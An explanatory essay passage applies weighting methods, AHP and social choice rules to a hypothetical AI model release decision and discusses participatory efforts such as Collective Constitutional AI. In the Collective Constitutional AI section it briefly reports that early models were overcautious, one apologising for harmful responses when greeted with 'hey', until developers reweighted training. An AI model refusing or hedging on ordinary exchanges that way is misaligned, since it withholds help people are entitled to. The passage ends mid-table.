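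Each weight implies a trade-off rate. The safety scale covers 5 percentage points of risk and the capability scale covers 20 months, so someone who would accept up to r months of delay to remove one point of risk has a safety weight of 5r / (5r + 20). The two limits then correspond to 2.4 and 6.4 months per point. The same rates follow directly from the table. Waiting six months removes 2.5 points of risk, or 2.4 months per point. Going from a later release to a restricted one removes another 1.25 points for the equivalent of eight more months, or 6.4 months per point. The weighted sum compares her rate with these two rates.

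### Swing weights

Swing weighting is a way to get exact weights by asking about changes of a stated size.

1. The analyst asks her to imagine an option that is worst on both scales, with a 5% risk and a 20-month delay.
2. She may improve one criterion from worst to best. She chooses to remove the risk, and this swing gets 100 points.
3. She says how many points the other swing, removing the delay, is worth in comparison.
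4. The analyst divides each number by the total.

If she gives the second swing 60 points, her safety weight is 100/160 = 0.625, and restricted release scores 70.6 against 70 for later release. If she gives it 65 points, the weight is 0.606, and later release leads by 70 to 69.4. The two answers correspond to 6.7 and 6.2 months of delay per point of risk, and few people could be sure which they meant. An analyst should therefore report a near-tie. Choosing the wrong option would matter little by her own standards, since the two differ by less than one point.

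### Importance without a range

Parnell and Trainor (2009) warn that many analysts set weights by importance alone and ignore the range of outcomes.

This mistake can reverse the release decision. Suppose the head rates the importance of safety at 9 and capability at 6, so w = 0.6. Later release wins with 70, against 69 for restricted release and 52 for immediate release. Then her staff redraw the safety scale so that 0 means a 20% chance of a serious incident instead of 5%. The risks stay the same, but the safety scores become 80, 92.5 and 98.75. With the same weight, immediate release now wins with 88, against 83.5 and 71.25.

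If she had stated a rate instead, the decision would have been the same on both scales. A weight of 0.6 on the first scale means six months per point. The same rate gives a safety weight of 0.86 on the second scale, and later release still scores higher.

A bare ranking also depends on the scales, since "safety matters more" means w > 0.5 only after someone has fixed both of them. On the first safety scale, the statement commits the stakeholder to accepting more than four months of delay for each point of risk reduction. On the second, it commits her only to more than one month, which doesn't rule out immediate release. The calculations that follow use the first scale and assume that she has seen it.

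### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is probably the best-known method of multi-criteria decision analysis. Its users compare criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If safety and capability are the only criteria, a score of 2 in favour of safety gives safety a weight of 2/3, and a score of 3 (moderately more important) gives it a weight of 3/4.

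In the release example, later release wins only if safety is between 0.6 and 1.6 times as important as capability. Someone who answers in whole numbers can produce that result only by rating the two equally important. Any preference for safety leads to restricted release, and any preference for capability leads to immediate release, so the scale practically excludes the compromise of later release.

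Critics have mostly objected to a different feature of the original AHP, the way it rescales the options' scores. Users also compare the options in pairs, and the method rescales the results so that the scores on each criterion add up to 1. With a safety weight of 0.6 and comparisons that match the scores above, restricted release narrowly beats later release, by 0.368 to 0.367. If a colleague then proposes a second restricted release through a different partner, with the same scores as the first, later release wins by 0.272 to 0.256, although neither it nor the first restricted release has changed.

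Belton and Gear published a reversal like this in 1983, and Dyer argued in 1990 that such reversals made AHP rankings arbitrary. Saaty and his supporters replied that people sometimes value a thing less when copies of it exist. They also offered a version that divides each score by the best one, so copies make no difference. In the example, that version puts later release just ahead with or without the copy. The argument about copies may hold for hats or paintings, but the original version is hard to defend for decisions like this one, because a second restricted release doesn't make the first one riskier or less useful.

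### Turning a ranking into weights

Perhaps the head can't say how many points the second swing is worth, only that it is worth less than the first. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys formulas that convert such a ranking into weights. The most famous is the rank-order centroid. With N criteria, the criterion in place i gets the weight

w_i = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N)

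With two criteria, the one ranked first gets a weight of (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75 and the second gets (1/2) / 2 = 0.25. The formula averages all the weights that fit the ranking. Safety is ranked first here, so its weight can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the middle of that range is 0.75.

An older formula, rank sum, gives the lowest-ranked criterion one point, the next-lowest two, and so on, then divides each criterion's points by the total to get its weight. Equal weighting gives every criterion the same weight regardless of rank.

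| Formula | Safety weight | Release now | Release later | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 60 | **70** | 62.5 |
| Rank sum | 0.67 | 46.7 | 70 | **73.3** |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.75 | 40 | 70 | **78.8** |

Restricted release scores highest under both formulas that use the ranking, but the centroid's result depends on how many criteria the analyst lists. If the staff split capability into usefulness and commercial lead, with the same scores on each, and the head still ranks safety first, the formula for three criteria gives safety a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611, and later release wins by 70 to 69.7. If they instead split safety into misuse and loss of control, and she ranks both above capability, the combined weight of the two is 0.889 and restricted release wins easily. A manager could therefore get a particular result by choosing how to divide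 the criteria.

Researchers test these formulas on simulated decisions. They make up true weights, give the formula only their order, and count how often it picks the option that scores highest under the true weights. Danielson reports that the centroid did better than equal weights and rank sum in early tests, and that some newer formulas do better still. He also warns that the centroid can misrepresent someone who sees the criteria as nearly equal. In this example, that is the person who should release later.

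People can often give a little more information than a ranking. In a method that Simos proposed in 1990, they rank cards that name the criteria and insert blank cards where the gap in importance seems larger. Danielson finds that such information about strength can improve the weights considerably, though Simos's method does no better than other good methods. The tests all assume that the person has true weights for the formula to approximate, but someone with an incomplete preference may have none.

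### Keeping every weight that fits

A more cautious analyst keeps every weight consistent with what the head has said, instead of picking one. She then eliminates any option that isn't best under at least one of those weights.

| What the head says about the two swings | Safety weight | Options that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | All three |
| Safety matters more | 0.5 to 1 | Release later, restricted release |
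| Safety matters more, but at most 1.5 times as much | 0.5 to 0.6 | Release later |
| Safety matters at least twice as much | 0.67 to 1 | Restricted release |

Knowing only that "safety matters more" therefore rules out immediate release, which scores at most 60 when w is 0.5 or higher, while later release always scores 70. The ranking doesn't settle the choice between the other two options. A rough upper or lower limit on w would be enough to choose between them, and many people could probably give one even if they couldn't give an exact figure.

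Eliminating options that are never best can rule out compromises. If later release scored 60 on both criteria instead of 70, it would never be best, because immediate release would beat it at any weight below 0.5 and restricted release would beat it at any weight above 0.46. Yet neither would beat it at every weight, and a person who dislikes doing badly on either criterion might reasonably prefer it. A weighted sum can't represent that preference, because it lets a very good score on one criterion make up for a very bad one on the other.

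If two options remain, the analyst can look for the one with the smaller maximum regret, which is the most points it could fall short of the other option at any allowed weight. When the weight may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, later release could fall short by 25 points (95 − 70, at w = 1) and restricted release by only 7.5 (70 − 62.5, at w = 0.5), so restricted release looks better. This result depends on allowing weights near 1, and a weight of 1 describes someone who would accept any delay for the smallest reduction in risk. If the head rules out weights above 0.7, the maximum regret for later release drops to 5.5, and later release becomes the better choice.

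### Where the figure of 77% comes from

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) measures how large a share of the possible weights supports each option. As Danielson describes it, the analyst can assume that all the weights consistent with the available information are equally likely. If safety matters more, restricted release is best for

(1 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.5) = 77%

of the weights, and later release for the other 23%. A busy executive could easily read this as a 77% chance that restricted release is the right choice. But the head never said that all these weights were equally plausible. Half of them imply that she would accept more than 12 months of delay per percentage point of risk. Other assumptions that fit the words "safety matters more" give very different results.

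| Assumption about the safety weight | Share of weights for which restricted release is best |
|---|---|
| All weights from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely | 77% |
| Weights near 0.5 are the most likely, and the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 1 | 59% |
| Safety matters at most twice as much, and all weights from 0.5 to 0.67 are equally likely | 31% |
| All weights from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, but 0 on the safety scale stands for a 20% risk | 27% |

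In the last row, immediate release is best for 41% of the weights, more than either alternative. The rank-order centroid has the same weakness because it averages the same evenly spread weights.

SMAA is more useful when an option wins for almost all the weights, such as 99%, because most reasonable assumptions would then lead to the same choice. At 77%, the analyst would learn more by asking the head one more question, such as whether she would accept an eight-month delay to remove 1.25 points of risk.

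### Applications to AI decisions

Researchers have begun to apply multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to choices about AI systems, mostly in hypothetical hospital settings. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) compares two diagnostic systems on a scale from 1 to 4. System A scores 4 on accuracy, 2 on privacy and 2 on fairness, and system B scores 3, 4 and 4. If accuracy has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest, A's total is 2 + 2w and B's is 4 − w, so A scores higher only if w exceeds 0.67. This happens in one of five clinical settings, the emergency department, where A scores 3.4 and B scores 3.3.

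The paper describes clinicians, patient advocates and public health officials with different priorities, but no real stakeholders supplied the weights. It acknowledges that the weights are illustrative and the scores hypothetical. Its sensitivity analysis is also weaker than it looks, because shifting weight between privacy and fairness can't change the result when each system scores the same on both. Only the weight on accuracy matters, and B wins under all four weightings tested because none puts accuracy above 0.67.

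The framework treats dignity, justice and privacy as intrinsic values, which people should respect for their own sake, and requires their weights to be greater than zero. That rule alone offers little protection, since a weight of 0.001 would satisfy it. A much stronger rule is that users should exclude options that violate a minimum standard on an intrinsic value before they add up any scores. If the head of the AI company excluded every option with more than a 2% chance of a serious incident, she would reject immediate release whatever her weights were, but she would still have to justify the 2% risk threshold.

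An earlier version, *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025), compares a similar pair of systems on accuracy and privacy alone. It calls the weights "stakeholder-defined", but the hospital is again hypothetical and the paper contains no new data.

Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) use a larger example, with four simulated scenarios in which a medical institution chooses among ten AI models that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They rank the models with five methods, including AHP and a weighted sum, and test how the rankings respond to changes in the weights. Using several methods is a valuable check because AHP and the weighted sum can disagree even at the same weight, as they did in the release example. The four sets of weights are meant to reflect realistic settings, but they don't record what an actual hospital's staff or patients wanted.

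These applications show that the calculations are easy, but they provide little evidence on whether real people can supply meaningful weights for an AI system or would accept the result.

### When a better formula may not help

All the methods above try to find, approximate or work around the unknown weight. Dobbe and colleagues (2021) argue that this approach can misdiagnose the problem. They describe three philosophical views of vagueness and link each to a way of dealing with it.

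| View of vagueness | What it would mean for the release decision | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| There is a sharp boundary, but people don't know where it lies | The head has a true weight that better questions could uncover | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Nothing in the world fixes the boundary | No set of scores could capture everything that matters | Let people refuse the system |
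| The boundary depends on how a community uses its words | People must first agree on what counts as a "serious incident" | Define standards and test for fair outcomes |

Dobbe and colleagues think each response is incomplete. Behaviour reveals little when people seldom face the choice, and a company rarely faces a release decision of this size. Refusal can stop a harmful system but may not lead to a better one. Agreeing on definitions often just leaves the disagreement to whoever has to apply them.

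Chang's idea of parity supports their objection. If later release and restricted release are on a par for the head, a small improvement to one may not settle the choice, as with the board member described earlier.

An analyst can describe such a person with a range of weights. If all the weights from 0.5 to 0.7 fit her views, neither option scores higher throughout the range, even if a slightly shorter delay raises the capability score of later release from 70 to 72. The meaning of the range depends on which view of vagueness is right. If she has a true weight that she doesn't know, 77% could be a rough estimate of the chance that restricted release suits her best. If she has no true weight, 77% is not the probability of anything, and calculating it more precisely would not make it less arbitrary.

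Dobbe and colleagues therefore want deliberation, with channels for affected people to object while developers decide what a system is for, what to include in its model, how to test it and how to deploy it. In the release example, affected people might reject the table itself, because "serious incident" could combine a cyberattack on a hospital with fraud against pensioners, and because the score for restricted release depends on the company's view of what everyone else would lose. Unlike customers, who can stop using a model they dislike, a hospital can't opt out of attacks that the model makes easier. Deliberation could also produce a fourth option, such as a restricted release that expands every month if nothing goes wrong.

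The objection is strongest against analysts who take the options and scores as given, but it offers less guidance on how to make the decision. Dobbe and colleagues propose a conceptual framework rather than a tested procedure, and they don't specify when discussion should end. They would keep open the option of not building a system if dissent persists. But the model stays unreleased while people deliberate, so a rule that requires agreement favours delay even though nobody has chosen how to weight the priorities.

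### The decision analysts' reply

Many practising decision analysts would agree that there may be no hidden weight to discover. Phillips, in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, accepts that a decision-maker's preferences are often "ill formed or absent". He brings the important people in an organisation together, builds a model with them, and lets them change the figures until they understand the problem well enough to act. He uses the model to help them deliberate rather than to calculate the right answer.

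In one of Phillips's cases, a British manufacturer's best-selling product, which brought in 70% of its revenue, had nearly killed a user. The managing director wanted a safer design, but the board rejected every change over 11 months of presentations. Phillips then helped to build a decision tree, a diagram of the options and the uncertain events that might follow each of them. At a board meeting, directors who disputed a probability or financial value tried their own figures. The old design came out ahead only if three of these changes to the figures were made together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting, without having agreed on every number.

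The case shows that people can sometimes agree on a decision while disagreeing about the inputs. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs between safety and other goals, because the comparison in the tree was largely financial and the safer design did better, so the directors didn't have to decide how much profit they would give up to protect a user. In the release example, the safer options do require a sacrifice, and a small change in the weight can reverse the choice.

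The managing director of the computer company ICL, who had £200 million to allocate, returned to the decision model a few days after the group had built it. He tried different assumptions, disliked one of the results, tried others, then suddenly announced that he knew what to do. "I get to try out the future before I have to live it," he told Phillips, who never learned what he decided. He may have been forming a new preference. The main danger of the approach is that a chief executive who wanted to release an AI model could use the same process to adjust the weights until immediate release won. Phillips regards a decision model as good enough when it no longer prompts new intuitions or when the decision-maker's unease has gone, and neither test would detect this. Writing down an acceptable range of trade-off rates before seeing any results would make such adjustment harder.

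His evidence also comes from his recollections of more than 50 years of consulting. The cases are real, unlike the invented hospitals, but they can't show how often the process fails or whether the same groups would have decided as well by talking without a model.

Phillips, like Dobbe and colleagues, rejects the idea that a calculation can make the choice. They differ more over who should take part. Phillips works with an accountable decision-maker and the people the decision-maker considers important, whereas Dobbe and colleagues want those who could be harmed to help define the problem, even if their weights differ from the decision-maker's.

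If the head of the company is sure she would accept more than 2.4 months of delay for each percentage point of risk removed, she can rule out immediate release and stop debating whether safety matters more than capability. She still has to decide whether cutting the risk from 1.5% to 0.25% justifies keeping the model from most of the people who want it. Her staff treated that loss as equal to eight more months of delay, but the people shut out might judge it very differently.

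## Combining the priorities of people who disagree

A regulator, or the people shut out by a restricted release, may weight safety differently from the company. Once several people have a say, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their priorities. In the release example, reasonable rules lead to different decisions from the same priorities.

### Three stakeholders and four rules

Suppose a developer, a regulator and a representative of the public have seen the scores for the three options. None can give an exact weight for safety, but each can give a range. The scores in the table use the midpoint of each range.

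| Stakeholder | Safety weight | Midpoint | Release now | Release later | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 68 | **70** | 56 |
| Regulator | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 44 | 70 | **75.5** |
| Public representative | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 44 | 70 | **75.5** |

They could combine these priorities in at least four ways.

1. Take the mean of the midpoints, which is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.6. At that weight, later release beats restricted release by 70 to 69.
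2. Take the median, which is 0.7. Restricted release wins by 75.5 to 70.
3. Hold a majority vote. Restricted release wins by two votes to one.
4. Choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Together the ranges cover every weight from 0.3 to 0.9, and an option's regret is always largest at one end or the other.

| Option | Regret at a weight of 0.3 | Regret at a weight of 0.9 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
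| Release now | 0 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Release later | 6 | 18.5 | **18.5** |
| Restricted release | 26.5 | 0 | 26.5 |

So later release wins under two rules and restricted release under the other two. The mean and the majority vote disagree because the mean counts how much each person would gain or lose. Switching from later to restricted release would take 14 points from the developer and give the other two 5.5 points each, or 11 in total. Comparing these totals makes sense only if a point is worth the same to all three people, which the scores can't show. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid this assumption for AI systems that serve people with different goals. They use only each person's ranking of the possible policies, and measure a policy's place in that ranking by the share of policies that fall below it.

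Even "take the average" is ambiguous, because the group could average either weights or trade-off rates. The midpoints correspond to rates of 2.7, 9.3 and 9.3 months of delay per percentage point of risk removed, which average 7.1. Restricted release is better than later release at any rate above 6.4, so the group would choose restricted release if it averaged rates but later release if it averaged weights. The median doesn't have this problem, because the middle person is the same in either unit.

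The midpoints also leave out some of the uncertainty. Restricted release beats later release only at weights above 0.615, and the regulator's and the representative's ranges both extend below that. If either of them settled on 0.6, the majority would favour later release. A group should agree on its rule before seeing these results, because choosing the rule afterwards is in effect choosing an option.

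### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority votes can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three options, this can happen only if each option is somebody's last choice. It cannot happen here because later release is nobody's last choice. Immediate release beats it only at weights below 0.375 and restricted release only at weights above 0.615, and no weight meets both conditions. With only two criteria, the person with the median weight is on the winning side of every vote, which is why the median and the majority vote agreed.

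A third criterion can remove this protection. Suppose the public representative points out that hospitals and power companies could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. They would get the model at once under an immediate or restricted release, so both options score 100 for early access, while a later release scores 0. The developer and the regulator give early access no weight, and their weights on safety stay within their original ranges.

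| Stakeholder | Weights on safety, capability and early access | Release now | Release later | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | **76** | 70 | 49.5 |
| Regulator | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 52 | **70** | 69 |
| Public representative | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 68 | 42 | **84** |

Immediate release beats later release by two votes to one, later release beats restricted release by two to one, and restricted release beats immediate release by two to one. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore make any of the three options win. If the group first votes between immediate and later release, immediate release wins and then loses to restricted release. If it starts with later against restricted release, immediate release wins in the end, and if it starts with immediate against restricted release, later release does.

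The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule is free of such problems. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too
- the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person always gets their way.

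*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) discusses the theorem among the results that show why collective decisions involve trade-offs between efficiency, fairness and resistance to manipulation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but recommends developing something like voting to manage it.

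Arrow's theorem covers only rules that rely solely on rankings and must work for every possible set of them. A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion if its members' preferences follow a simple pattern, as they did with two criteria, or if it uses scores instead of rankings. In the three-criterion case, the mean scores are 67.5 for restricted release, 65.3 for immediate release and 60.7 for later release, so restricted release wins, provided that the group accepts that everyone's points are worth the same.

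### Exaggerated priorities

Averaging rewards people who exaggerate. If the public representative reports a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.7, the mean rises to 0.617 and restricted release wins. The developer can reverse this by reporting 0.3 instead of 0.4. If all three keep exaggerating, the developer eventually reports 0 and the others report 1, so the mean is 0.67 and restricted release wins. The average then reflects only how many people are on each side, as a vote would.

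A median is harder to shift this way. It stays at 0.7 if the representative reports 1, and also if the developer reports 0. The developer can't move it at all while the other two both report 0.7. If the representative reported 0.8 instead, the developer could move the median only by reporting more than 0.7, which would push it further from the developer's own 0.4.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends using medians to set the numerical thresholds that an AI system must meet before deployment. Suppose five stakeholders would accept at most a 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10% chance of a serious incident. The median is 1% and the mean is 2.7%. If the last person says 50% instead, the mean rises to 10.7% and the median stays at 1%.

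This works as long as each person is less satisfied the further the result moves from their own figure. Honest answers are harder to guarantee when a group must choose both what to measure and where to set the limits, which Bachmann and colleagues describe as an open problem. When people can rank three or more options in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every rule under which any option can win either always lets one particular voter decide or sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

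The median also doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. It would be the same whether the developer's weight was 0.4 or 0. People can still influence it by changing who takes part. If a second developer with a weight of 0.4 joined, the two middle values would be 0.4 and 0.7, so the median would be 0.55 and later release would win.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public write the principles for a real language model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. Its staff had written the existing one. During training, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those choices shape the final system.

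Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process.

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Everyone had to have discussed generative AI or read about it in the news, because people in earlier trials who hadn't were often confused.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after at least 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with.
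3. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person and 34 per statement.
4. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that they considered hateful, meaningless or irrelevant, which left 275.
5. The researchers selected the statements with the most support across opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training.

For the selection, software divided participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

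GAC = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and be included. One with 95% support in group A and 60% in group B would score 0.57 and be excluded. Yet about 83% of all participants would support it if group A were nearly twice as large as group B, as in the raw data.

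*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group to reach the cut-off of 0.723, so the larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one. But the rule protected only the two groups the software found. If disabled people made up 10% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. The cut-off also had no democratic basis. The researchers chose it because they expected training to work more reliably with a constitution about as long as the existing one.

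About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
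|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |

The last two human ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call that difference only just significant, while Anthropic's shorter account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. The public's constitution therefore reduced the model's bias and did little or no harm to its usefulness. But none of the tests measured whether the model followed the constitution's principles.

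The experiment's evidence is weakest on trade-offs. Participants voted on each statement separately, so they could ask for an AI that was as helpful as possible and also never did harm. When statements openly conflicted, the selection rule tended to remove them. For example, neither the statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights nor the one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare got enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between the remaining principles to the model.

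In practice, the developers made the most important choice. Early versions of the model were so overcautious that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training, and found that this weight mattered far more than it had expected. Nobody asked the 1,002 participants what the weight should be, although it is probably the closest thing in the experiment to the safety weight in the release example.

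### Later work and the 2023 assemblies

Later research addresses some of these gaps. *C3AI* (2025) develops ways to write constitutions and test whether models follow particular principles. In 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released CoVal, a dataset in which people rank four AI responses to an ethical question and can mark any of them as unacceptable. These rankings give more information than agreement with a general principle because each person has to choose between actual responses. Anthropic also published *What 81,000 people want from AI* in 2026, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites. A sample that large makes percentages more precise, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

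Taiwan's digital ministry took part in a related series of "alignment assemblies" in 2023. One of them, held in June with OpenAI, used a tool called All Our Ideas to rank competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. The tool shows people two ideas at a time and asks them to pick one, so unlike the participants in Anthropic's experiment, they couldn't endorse both. About 1,000 Americans took the survey and helped set the agenda for an online discussion.

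All Our Ideas scores each idea by how often it would beat another one picked at random, so the ranking can depend on what else is on the list.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Honesty | Harmlessness | Politeness |
| 30 | Harmlessness | Politeness | Honesty |
| 10 | Politeness | Harmlessness | Honesty |

Honesty beats both harmlessness and politeness by 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. Harmlessness gets only 40% against honesty but 90% against politeness, so it ranks first with an average of 65%. Without politeness on the list, honesty would have ranked first. This breaks Arrow's second condition and gives whoever writes the list some control over the ranking. As in most of the polls, the choices also don't specify how much of each value is at stake.

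### Asking what people could accept

AI researchers are increasingly interested in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that developers should use it when people give conflicting feedback on a model's answers. Conitzer and two of those colleagues, Heitzig and Holliday, also organised *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2026 Europe*, a workshop in Paris in February 2026.

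Heitzig and Holliday belong to a team led by Markus Brill that works directly on safety. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, lists their project as *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*. The team wants to combine different people's views on acceptable risks and safety conditions and use the result in a "gatekeeper" AI that limits the dangers from AI agents.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the project, is about which options society should permit rather than which one is best. Each person ranks the options and also says which are acceptable. The group may then rule out an option if too few people accept it, if it is disproportionately bad for a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

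For minorities, they propose a rule called the approval-weighted veto core. A group of people can block an option if all of them find it unacceptable and

(people in the group) / (people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it)

Suppose each stakeholder in the release example accepts any option that scores at least 60 at the midpoint of their range. The developer rejects restricted release, while the regulator and the public representative reject immediate release.

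1. Two people accept restricted release, and the developer prefers both other options to it. Since 1/2 is greater than 1 − 2/3, the developer can block it alone.
2. One person accepts immediate release, and the other two prefer both alternatives to it. Since 2/1 is greater than 1 − 2/3, they can block it.
3. Everyone accepts later release, so nobody can block it.

Only later release remains under this rule. A rule that permitted anything a majority accepts would also have allowed restricted release. Small minorities have much less power in larger groups. Under the first rule, 10% of the people can be sure of blocking about 11% of the options, and 40% can block about 67%.

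Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including CoVal and surveys on elections and kidney transplants. By their measure, majority approval allowed options that were unfair to a minority in 50 of the 319 CoVal cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, while the approval-weighted rule never did. Minority protection therefore makes a practical difference, but none of the five datasets includes a question about how much risk or delay people would accept.

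The method has weaknesses for a release decision. It depends on the list of options, so a developer could gain blocking power by adding several versions of immediate release that it prefers to a restricted release. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully. If the regulator and the representative falsely called later release unacceptable, they could block that too, leaving no options. The model would then presumably stay unreleased, which would favor whoever minds waiting least.

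*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find an option everyone accepts while asking as few yes-or-no questions as possible. If no single model satisfies everyone, a mixture of models might. For example, a company could send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one, so that the average risk falls below everyone's limit. This could limit the harm from accidental errors, but it offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker who kept trying would reach the riskier model after 1.1 attempts on average.

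### Who counts, and for how much

All these rules assume somebody has already decided who takes part. Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that society has no single ethical view for an AI to follow, because the result depends on whose views count and how researchers measure and combine them.

Vineis and colleagues count anyone affected by a system's decisions as a stakeholder, including "symbolic" entities, which could presumably cover future generations. Bachmann and colleagues also include everyone affected, but their model of a deployed system leaves out the company that controls it, because the company already has the final say over what the system does. In the release example, leaving out the developer would settle the choice in favor of restricted release. The mean and the median would both be 0.7, and restricted release would also have the smaller maximum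 regret, at 7.5 points against 18.5. Whether the developer takes part therefore matters more in this example than which of the four rules is used.

The result also depends on the developer's share of the weight. If the other two split the rest equally, the weighted mean favours later release when the developer's share is above about 28% and restricted release when it is below. There are at least four ways to set that share.

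Equal votes are the easiest to defend, because nobody has to prove that their interests matter more. But the group still has to decide who gets a vote. If three institutions get one vote each, the developer has a third of the votes, whereas if every citizen gets one, its staff have almost none. Equal votes can also mean that the same people lose every time. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a proportional standard, under which a group that makes up a third of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least a third of the decisions. That seems fair for a chatbot that recommends universities. It is much harder to justify for dangerous models, because caution in seven of ten releases can't make up for a catastrophe caused by one of the other three.

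Another approach gives more weight to those who could suffer the most harm, because they have the most at stake and often can't opt out. The welfare experiments also suggest that other people may misjudge what those at risk want. But exposure is difficult to measure, because deciding who is most exposed requires the same risk estimates that experts dispute. Greater exposure also doesn't always mean a stronger preference for safety. A hospital patient, for example, might be especially vulnerable to a cyberattack and also especially likely to benefit from a new treatment.

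Experts have a good claim to extra weight on the facts, but a weaker claim to decide how many months of delay a percentage point of risk is worth, since that is a value judgement. Suppose they find that six months of work would lower the chance of a serious incident to 1%, not 1.5%. The safety score of later release rises from 70 to 80. At a weight of 0.7, later release now beats restricted release by 77 to 75.5, so all three stakeholders prefer it at their midpoints, although none of them has changed their values.

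Regulators and legislators can claim legal authority. They can enforce a decision, courts can review it, and in a democracy voters can eventually remove the people responsible. But their authority usually ends at the border, and a model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who had no vote. The law may also leave the main decision to the developer, as California's does.

I would let experts estimate the risks, ask a representative sample of the public for trade-off rates and take the median, and give the people most exposed to harm a limited veto. A legislature should choose these rules because it is the easiest body to hold to account. Bachmann and colleagues would rather have something like a deliberative council with expert advisers set the weights. A council could consider them more carefully than most legislatures would, but somebody would first have to decide who sits on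 it.

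## Whether people give the same answer twice

The median of people's trade-off rates is a poor basis for a law if the same people would state very different rates a month later. Most surveys about AI can't show whether people's answers would change, because each person answers only once. One of the most detailed tests of response stability concerns kidneys rather than AI.

### Ten rounds of the same decisions

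In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs, three easy and three hard, appeared in every session. The researchers switched the order of the patients and features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

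One study recruited 30 people and a larger one recruited 82, but the analyses included only those who answered at least half the questions, 19 and 52 people respectively. People who stick with a repetitive task for two weeks may be more careful than average, so the results could understate how often others would change their answers.

Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient that person chose more often. The table shows results from the larger study.

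| Repeated pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | Over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Hard pair A | 63% | 85.8% |
| Hard pair B | 53% | 86.4% |
| Hard pair C | 72% | 87.9% |

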